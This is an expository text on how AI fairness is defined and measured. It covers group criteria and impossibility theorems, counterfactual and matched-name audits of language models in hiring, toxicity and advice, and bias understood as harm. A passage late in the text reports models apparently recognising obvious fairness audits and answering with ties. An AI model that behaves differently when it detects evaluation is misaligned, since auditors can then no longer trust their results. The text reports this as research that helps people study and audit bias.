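Group fairness is a family of criteria that require some statistic to be equal across groups. Let $G$ be an applicant's group, let $Y$ be 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and let $\hat{Y}$ be 1 if the system accepts the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=B)$$

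Equal opportunity looks only at qualified applicants and requires the system to accept the same share of them in each group. This share is the true positive rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,G=B)$$

Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds a matching one for unqualified applicants, whose acceptance rate is the false positive rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=y,G=B)\quad\text{for }y=0\text{ and }y=1$$

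Predictive parity starts from the people the system accepted and requires the same share of them to be qualified:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=1,G=A)=P(Y=1\mid \hat{Y}=1,G=B)$$

A qualified applicant will care most about equal opportunity, because it concerns her chance of being accepted. Predictive parity is more useful to the manager who reads the list of accepted candidates, because it means that accepted candidates from each group are equally likely to be qualified.

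Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. The system accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
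| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of accepted who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, so equal opportunity does too. Demographic parity fails. The ratio of the selection rates is 24 to 45, or 0.53, far below the 0.8 warning threshold of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice. Predictive parity also fails, since one in nine accepted candidates from group A is unqualified, compared with one in three from group B.

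Raising group B's rate to reach demographic parity would require the firm to accept 45 people from a group with 20 qualified members, so at least 25 of those accepted would be unqualified. Lowering group A's rate instead would require the firm to reject at least 26 qualified people from that group. Hardt and colleagues object to the criterion partly for this reason. Even a system that made no mistakes would fail, because it would accept 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. They add that a system could pass by choosing carefully in one group and accepting the same percentage of the other at random.

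Despite these objections, demographic parity has the advantage of being the only one of the four criteria that doesn't use $Y$. If the firm's past managers decided who counts as qualified and underrated group B, the figures of 50 and 20 already reflect that unfairness. The other three criteria rely on those figures being correct. A tester who distrusts the labels therefore has a reason to look at selection rates, even though equal rates are generally a poor target.

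### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict between these criteria became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, because an equally reliable label produces this disparity when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

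Her argument needs only a little algebra. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), $PPV$ the share of accepted people who are qualified, $FPR$ the false positive rate and $FNR$ the share of qualified people whom the system rejects. Qualified people whom the system accepts make up $p(1-FNR)$ of the group, and unqualified ones make up $(1-p)FPR$. The ratio of unqualified to qualified among the accepted is $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Putting these together gives

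$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

For group A this is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8. Both equal 0.1, as expected. If the firm requires the same $PPV$ for both groups, their error rates must differ, because $p/(1-p)$ is four times as large for group A. Suppose the firm improves the system for group B until it accepts 16 qualified people and only 2 unqualified ones. Predictive parity then holds, with a $PPV$ of 89% for both groups, and equal opportunity still holds. But an unqualified applicant from group A still has a 10% chance of acceptance, compared with 2.5% for one from group B, so equalized odds fail.

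Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that output probabilities. They combined calibration within groups with two balance conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group are qualified. The balance conditions require qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people to do so too.

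The same applicants show why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. Balance makes the average score of qualified people, $y$, the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of unqualified people, $x$. So $50y+50x=50$ in group A, and $20y+80x=20$ in group B. These simplify to $x=1-y$ and $4x=1-y$, which gives $x=0$ and $y=1$. The system can therefore meet the conditions only by giving every qualified person a 1 and everyone else a 0.

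The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the only other exception is equal base rates. They also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The size of the problem in practice therefore depends on how accurate the system is and how much the base rates differ. If 48 people in group B were qualified instead of 20, the original system would have a $PPV$ of 88.1% for group B and 88.9% for group A, a difference that would concern few people.

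A gap in a single statistic can look large or small depending on whether the tester reports it as a difference or a ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which presents newer impossibility results, compares groups by the ratio of their error rates instead of the more common difference. Error rates of 1% and 3% are only two percentage points apart, but one is three times the other.

### Occupations and pronouns

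Early tests of language systems applied these ideas to narrow tasks with known answers. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, removed the opening sentence that named the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the remaining text. Recruiters make similar judgments when they search the web for candidates.

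The simplest classifier, which used only a list of the words present, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. This gap is a failure of equal opportunity. Of every 1,000 surgeons in the test data, 146 were women. A recruiter using the classifier would find about 80 of them and 606 of the men, so women's share of the candidates would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%. Across occupations, the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men had a correlation of 0.85 with the percentage of women in the occupation, and the classifier recognised men at a lower rate than women in occupations that women dominate. In simulations where each round's recognised candidates formed the next round's pool, the minority gender's share kept shrinking.

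De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps narrowed with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation fell only to 0.74. A separate classifier could still predict gender from the remaining text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, in a sample balanced so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers could not say whether men and women in the same job describe themselves differently or specialise in different things. Someone who defines bias as unequal results would call the classifier biased in either case, but an employer who needs a particular specialism might not.

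Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested a more basic skill, deciding whom a pronoun refers to. Their dataset, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. Some follow the pattern of "The mechanic called the receptionist because she had repaired the car", where the meaning shows that "she" is the mechanic, although employment statistics make the receptionist more likely to be a woman. In other sentences, grammar alone determines the answer. A system passes if it does equally well whether the right answer matches the statistics or contradicts them.

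The best system of the time had an F1 score of 76.0 on stereotyped sentences that required knowledge of the world and 49.4 on the counter-stereotyped ones. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the right links it finds. The average gap across the three systems tested was 21.1 points. Comparing scores for men and women would have missed this gap, because a system that always followed the stereotype would be right about half the time for both "he" and "she".

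Zhao and colleagues retrained the neural system on its original training text plus a gender-reversed copy, and gave it debiased word vectors. The scores became 63.9 and 62.8, while its result on a standard benchmark fell from 67.7 to 66.3. They also found that reversing gender in ordinary text had barely reduced the original system's performance, which suggests that it relied on gender mainly when other clues were weak. They warned that a system that passes WinoBias may still be biased, although failing it does show gender bias.

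### Toxicity classifiers and the trouble with labels

Platforms use toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five datasets of labelled tweets and ran the classifiers on tweets from two groups of users. One group wrote mostly in language associated with African Americans, and the other in language associated with white Americans. The classifiers flagged the first group's tweets more often for nine of the eleven kinds of abuse they predicted. One classifier marked 17% of the first group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second group's.

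These figures measure demographic parity, so they don't show that the flags were wrong. One set may have contained more offensive tweets. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same slur or insult, and most of the gaps shrank but didn't disappear.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured errors instead, using one of the same datasets. Among tweets that human annotators had not labelled offensive, their classifier flagged 46.3% of those written in African American English (AAE) and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it favoured AAE speakers. Annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets in that dataset offensive, so a classifier could flag nearly all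 of them and still be right most of the time.

Sap and colleagues then tested the labels by asking crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and telling some of them which dialect the tweet was probably in. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers had this information. About three quarters of the workers were white, and many had apparently mistaken ordinary usage for abuse.

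That also undermines the false positive rate. If an annotator wrongly labels a friendly AAE tweet offensive and the classifier flags it, the tester counts the flag as correct. The real gap may therefore be wider than 46.3% versus 9.0%. Every criterion that uses $Y$ has this weakness, which matters most when the people who supply $Y$ share the prejudice being studied.

Some older tools still rate African American English as more toxic than standard English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave it an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high. Scores alone don't remove posts, and Ghimire argues that the more serious harm comes when a platform applies a single, seemingly neutral cut-off to them.

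### Gaps in current models

Large language models now do many of these tasks without special training, and the gaps remain. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, tested on a smaller version of the biography data, named the right occupation for 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. The overall gap in true positive rates was only about 6 points, but most of the inequality appeared only when each occupation was measured separately. The root mean square of those gaps, an average in which opposite gaps can't cancel out, was 28.5.

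*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used a parity measure on 30,000 of the same biographies. The measure was the percentage of a model's predictions for one gender that would have to change for the mix of predicted occupations to match the other gender's. Among the small open models tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 47.1% of the time and had a gap of 28.3%, while SmolLM2-1.7B had a smaller gap of 13.3% but was right only 28.7% of the time. Men and women in the data have different jobs, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap, which is essentially Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity.

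Selection rates are also the usual measure in hiring. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o selected men and women at nearly the same rate but showed a substantial gap by race. When the study split applicants by race and gender together, every general-purpose model it tested fell below the four-fifths line. The lowest ratio was 0.62, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The study favours a specialised rival product, Match Score, so its ranking should be treated with caution. Splitting applicants by both attributes is still useful, because selection rates can look balanced for each attribute alone while a particular combination has a low rate.

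A person may also get less accurate answers because of how they write. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite exam-style questions in six varieties of English without changing the answers. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% in standard American English, 69.2% in African American English and 68.7% in Singaporean English. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the older Mistral 7B scored 85.4% in standard American English and 79.8% in Singaporean English.

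Pan and colleagues emphasise larger drops, of up to about 20 points, which they get by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in standard English. On that subset the score starts at 100% and can only fall. Any rewording that changed some of the model's answers would lower it, and questions the model got right only in dialect are left out. The smaller figures are therefore the fairer comparison. They may still understate the drop for real speakers, since the researchers cite evidence that models do worse on dialect written by people than on dialect generated by software.

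For chatbots, the gap between groups may be in the style of the reply. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real tweets and found that all six tended to prefer a standard English continuation, even after a passage in African American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on real conversations and found that a model's ability to detect the dialect's grammar did not reliably carry over into using it. It is unclear what equal treatment would mean here, because some Black users want to choose when a model uses the dialect.

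A model's confidence, as well as its accuracy, can differ between groups. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested models on WinoBias sentences in which grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. It found that Google's Gemma-2-9B had the largest gender gap in calibration, because its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely for male pronouns than for female ones.

Published error rates lag behind the release of new models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) covers several recent models, but instead of error rates it measures how often a model attributes a phrase stereotyped for one gender to the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this much more for feminine phrases than for masculine ones (scores of 0.311 and 0.013). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference, and all their scores were near 0.1. Equal scores mean that a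 model followed both sets of stereotypes to a similar degree, which could still be a high degree.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

All these tests require a fixed task and population. A general-purpose model has no fixed task or population, and Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can guarantee that such a model is fair by any of the established technical standards.

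A bank can delete the gender column from a table of borrowers, but the web text used to train a language model has no such column. Personal attributes appear throughout the text, and removing them damages its meaning. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without Portugal, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy. Models can also guess an author's age, location and gender from ordinary posts.

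This is a convincing case against unawareness, but Hardt and colleagues had already rejected unawareness for ordinary tabular data. A model can satisfy equal opportunity even if it has information about people's groups, but a tester needs to know each person's group and the right answer to check. Messy data causes a different problem for group fairness, because text from the whole web doesn't describe a definite population for which a developer could equalise the rates.

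Anthis and colleagues' stronger argument is that people use one model in too many places for too many purposes. Suppose the CV assistant accepts 90% of qualified applicants with conventional CVs and 50% of those with unusual ones. At the first office, three quarters of the qualified applicants in each group have conventional CVs, so the true positive rate is 80% for both groups. At a new office, only a quarter of the qualified applicants in group B have conventional CVs, so that group's rate drops to 60% while group A's stays at 80%. The same model therefore satisfies equal opportunity at the first office but not at the new one.

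*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee fairness for an arbitrary task. Even for two tasks chosen in advance, a representation can't in general guarantee equalized odds unless the groups have equal success rates. *Fair Representation* (2021), by contrast, describes representations that, for tasks unknown in advance, satisfy seven group criteria exactly where the criteria don't conflict and approximately where they do.

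Anthis and colleagues object to fair representations in general because they remove information about the group. A lender may want gender removed, but someone asking about a pregnancy or editing an email about a family quarrel needs the model to keep it. If a developer removed every sensitive attribute to suit every task, the model would have little information left.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that a system built from several models can be unfair even if each model is fair separately. Suppose a firm screens CVs with one model and cover letters with another, and each accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. In group A the two models make unrelated mistakes, so 64% of qualified applicants pass both. In group B both models reject the same people, so 80% pass. Each model satisfies equal opportunity, but the process as a whole doesn't. The firm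 can discover this by measuring the process from end to end instead of only testing each model separately. The paper also showed that designers can combine parts that look unfair into a fair system.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for what Anthis and colleagues establish. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a theorem from stated assumptions, while Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problems. They still make a good case against a blanket certificate of fairness, mainly because of their argument from many populations and uses. That case applies equally to vendors who would offer such a certificate based on a benchmark. Anthis and colleagues also doubt that "trick tests" such as pronoun puzzles can show whether a model is fair.

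Fairness can be assessed one use at a time. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) defines a use case as a model together with the population of prompts it will receive, and matches measures to it. Experiments with five models and five sets of prompts showed that results on one set are likely to overstate or understate the risk on another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models across nine areas of application, weighting each area by how much harm a biased result would do. No model was consistently fair across areas, and models trained to reason step by step did better in medical decision support but worse in education.

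This approach is workable for the engineering firm, which can draw a sample of its own applicants, have several people judge who is qualified without seeing names, run the whole screening process and compare the rates between groups. It has to repeat the test when it opens an office abroad or changes the model, and it needs enough qualified people in each group for a meaningful comparison. A chatbot that drafts letters and discusses people's worries is harder to assess this way because many of its answers have no agreed right version, so there is no $Y$ from which to compute an error rate.

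## Bias as a changed answer when only the group changes

The engineering firm's assistant gives John's CV 58 points and Mary's 56, although only the names differ. People who define bias as a changed answer call this two-point gap the bias. They argue that like cases should be treated alike. Nothing relevant to the job differs between the two CVs, so the group that the name indicates must have caused the gap.

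Researchers call this comparison a counterfactual test. It doesn't need labels such as past hiring decisions, so past managers' prejudices can't distort the result, and it also works on a chatbot's open-ended answers. When a firm accepts fewer Black applicants than white ones, differences in their CVs may be the cause. A matched pair, two CVs that differ only in the applicant's group, rules that out. Matched pairs can also reveal bias when selection rates are equal, as when a model favours men for engineering jobs and women for office jobs but accepts the same share of each overall.

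### The causal definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To work out what would have happened, they need a causal model, which is a set of equations for which facts about a person cause which others. Let $G$ be the person's group, $X$ the other facts on record, $U$ the unrecorded background factors that group membership doesn't affect, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every other group $g'$ and every possible prediction $y$,

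$$P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow g}(U)=y\mid X=x,G=g)=P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow g'}(U)=y\mid X=x,G=g)$$

The arrow means we set the group to a chosen value and let everything it causes change too. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because they describe the real person.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. As an invented illustration, let a driver's liking for red be $X=U+2G$, where $U$ is aggressiveness and $G$ is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others. A member with an $X$ of 5 must have a $U$ of 3. If she belonged to another race, her $U$ would still be 3, but her $X$ would fall to 3. A premium based on $X$ alone would fall from 5 to 3, so it is unfair, even though the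 insurer never looks at race. A premium based on $X-2G$ is fair because it takes race into account and is 3 either way.

Counterfactual fairness covers more than a change of name. The CV assistant's penalty for career breaks violates it if the causal model implies that Mary would not have taken a year off for a baby had she been a man, even if the assistant ignores names. Changing her name to John wouldn't reveal the violation, because the break would still be on the CV.

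The definition is therefore only as reliable as the causal model, and people can disagree about whether gender caused Mary's break. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying it must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual world. Researchers also disagree about whether the definition adds anything to the group criteria. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity (equal selection rates), and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that equivalence. If Rosenblatt is right, Hardt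 and colleagues' objection to demographic parity also applies to counterfactual fairness.

### Swapping words in a text

Nobody has a causal model of everything people write, so tests of language systems usually change only the words. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replace one group term with another and compare a classifier's scores. Write $f(x)$ for the score of a text $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ for the set of copies with a different group term. They require

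$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }x'\in\Phi(x)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest gap the tester will tolerate. Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. On real comments that people had judged non-toxic, swapping the term changed the score by 0.14 on average.

Garg and colleagues tried several remedies. Replacing every identity word with the same marker brought the gap to zero, but both sentences then scored 0.61, so the classifier was wrong about both groups. A training penalty on any difference in score between a comment and its swapped copy worked better. At the strongest setting, both sentences scored 0.14 and the average gap fell to 0.002, with almost no change in overall performance. For identity words left out of training, however, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

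Equal scores are not always correct. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight." Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. Their retrained classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. They therefore recommend testing mainly on non-toxic comments, where such pairs should be rarer.

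They also discuss a more basic objection. If race is a social construction that affects a person's whole life, it may make no sense to imagine changing it while everything else stays fixed. Garg and colleagues answer that they change only words, not people. This answer is convincing for a toxicity filter, which judges words, but less so for a CV, where a name matters as a clue to the person. Swapping names on a CV measures how a model reacts to that clue. This is narrower than what Kusner and colleagues defined, but it still matters to the applicant.

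### How a matched-name audit works

Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran a field experiment with names that Caliskan and colleagues later tested in word vectors. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one racial group, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not recognise as distinctively African American. They answered most advertisements with two stronger and two weaker CVs, and randomly gave one CV in each pair a Black-sounding name.

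Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was equivalent to the effect of about eight more years of experience. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Because the names were randomly assigned to the CVs, differences in qualifications can't explain these results.

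Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the same approach to 14 language models. They started with about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each one, they built four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one candidate in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Using a fixed prompt, they asked each model to act as a hiring manager, read one candidate's profile and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero to limit randomness. The experiment produced 24,024 complete pairs per model.

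Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. Let $b$ be the number in which just the white candidate got a "yes", $c$ the number in which just the Black candidate did, and $n$ the total:

$$\text{gap}=100\times\frac{b-c}{n}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. To check that this wasn't chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which measures how far $b$ and $c$ are from an even split:

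$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here it comes to 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Of the 12 newer models with gender results, ten favoured women, most strongly Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, at 5.80 points. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

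| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No gap below half a point in this table remains significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first pushed models from the prejudice in their training text towards favouring minorities, and later brought them closer to neutral. This explanation fits the results, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't examine how any of the models were trained. They consider bias for or against minorities unfair, which follows from defining bias as a changed answer.

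### Audits that disagree

In 2023, Anthropic reported that one of its own models favored minorities and women. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write templates for yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and kept 70 of them. They filled each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 prompts. A second set of prompts stated the person's age but gave a name instead of race and gender. The dataset is called DiscrimEval.

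Tamkin and colleagues converted the model's probability $p$ of answering "yes" to log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so that differences near 0% or 100% wouldn't look artificially small. A group's discrimination score is its average log odds minus that of a 60-year-old white man. If he had a 50% chance of a "yes", a group with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when names implied race than when the prompt stated it, and the effect for Black people was not significant with names.

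Rewriting the prompts in an emotional style increased the discrimination, and rewriting them as a formal list of facts reduced it, but neither changed its direction. Adding a statement that the law forbids considering protected characteristics cut the average score to about 0.15, while the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

That remedy may not work in practice. *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a 2026 review by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, cites a 2025 hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. In another 2025 audit cited in the review, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias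 in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit of models' advice, in which names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes across 42 prompt templates.

In their own experiment, Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. When told to consider the whole profile, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in more than the name, because the researchers wanted wording that reflects how people often describe women and men. In one example the woman is a "people manager" and the man a "technical lead", and an employer could reasonably pay those two differently.

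They therefore ran another test on 300 CVs with identical wording, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still gave higher estimates for men when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

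### Problems with names and prompts

Changing only the name keeps the cases alike, but a name is a weak and ambiguous signal. It can suggest class or age as well as race, or it can stand out because it is unusual. To check for class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the typical education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. An auditor can state age in the profile, as Gao and colleagues and Tamkin and colleagues did. To control for rarity, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* added a group of rare surnames with no link to high status.

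Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group, so that a few odd names couldn't determine the result. They also checked whether models recognized the intended group. Four models almost always recognized it in the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. If a model doesn't recognize the group, identical answers aren't evidence that it would treat the group equally.

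The format of the question can matter too. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the name, and the models rated them, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap in the yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and couldn't rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

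Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest effect of race, but the data were too noisy to show that the effect of position was larger. The models also seemed to detect obvious audits. When given the same application under four names, they ranked all four as tied every time, and when asked what the request was for, they classified it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are weak evidence about racial bias.

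Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the audit by giving the four candidates applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. They also ran a placebo version with no racial difference, and planted artificial disparities to see whether their method would detect them. Their method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it was unreliable for disparities of 0.10 or less.

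In one of their own checks, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the scores for Black names by 0.32 points, until they noticed that the two groups had received different applications. The effect was only 0.01 points when the applications were the same. They recommend that auditors use several question formats and check every subset of the data for such mismatches.

### When the user is the one being judged

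In a hiring audit, the model judges someone on behalf of an employer. A chatbot may also treat its own users differently based on their name or gender, which they often mention. Fairness to the user is called first-person fairness, and a tester can measure it by sending the same request under different names and comparing the replies. In 2024, OpenAI released a study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's responses. Keita and colleagues list it among the studies that examine only one kind of output.

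*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to users who describe their own bad behaviour. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 conflict scenarios, some between partners and others in public or at work. Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders for the two people, and other models checked them for hints of gender. The researchers then turned each scenario into a request for advice from the person at fault. In one request, the user has spent the money for a shared beehive's winter sugar on something else. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, and the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend.

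Ten models answered both versions of every scenario, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers for features such as punitive words, empathy and whether they put all the blame on the user. In the conflicts between partners, the models put all the blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women, and used 3.3 more punitive words per answer to men. Answers to women contained about 9 percentage points more empathy. GPT-5.4 put all the blame on men in 90.2% of cases and on women in 67.9%. In the public conflicts, the average gap in full blame was about 6 percentage points.

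When a second model scored the answers, 97.5% of the gaps had the same direction as under Gemini. Three human annotators compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the user's gender, and their majority view matched the automatic scores 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the feature.

Differences in physical strength can't explain most of the result. They could make the counterfactuals asymmetric, since a man who uses force against a woman is on average more dangerous than a woman who uses force against a man. But the gap in full blame was 19 points for minor violence and 26 points for invasion of privacy, where strength hardly matters.

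A more serious problem is that the partner's gender changes along with the user's, so the models may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* by rewriting 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum with all four combinations of user and partner gender. In one dispute, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree is worth the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a man, and three of them blamed him when the partner was a woman.

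Across all the disputes, making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. The practical effect is smaller than these ratios suggest, since changing a gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts, and about a third of those changes went against women. Still, the results suggest that much of the 23-point gap between partners in GAMA-Bench reflects protectiveness towards the girlfriend. The 6-point gap in the public conflicts better isolates the effect of the user's own gender, because the other person's gender is never stated.

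## Bias as harm to people

People who define bias as harm hold that a gap between groups isn't a bias until someone says what is harmful about it, how, to whom and why. In GAMA-Bench's public conflicts, for example, models blamed men more than women by 6 points, but this doesn't show who is worse off. A harsh reply may insult a man, but if a man and a woman both behaved badly, the woman may have received worse advice because she wasn't told plainly that she was at fault.

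In their 2020 survey, Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias an inherently normative process, meaning that it always involves judging some behaviour good and other behaviour harmful. Researchers had presented several quite different findings as obvious cases of "racial bias". For example, word vectors placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, and toxicity classifiers scored African American English as more offensive. The first finding concerns how text portrays Black people and the second concerns what happens to them when they write, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

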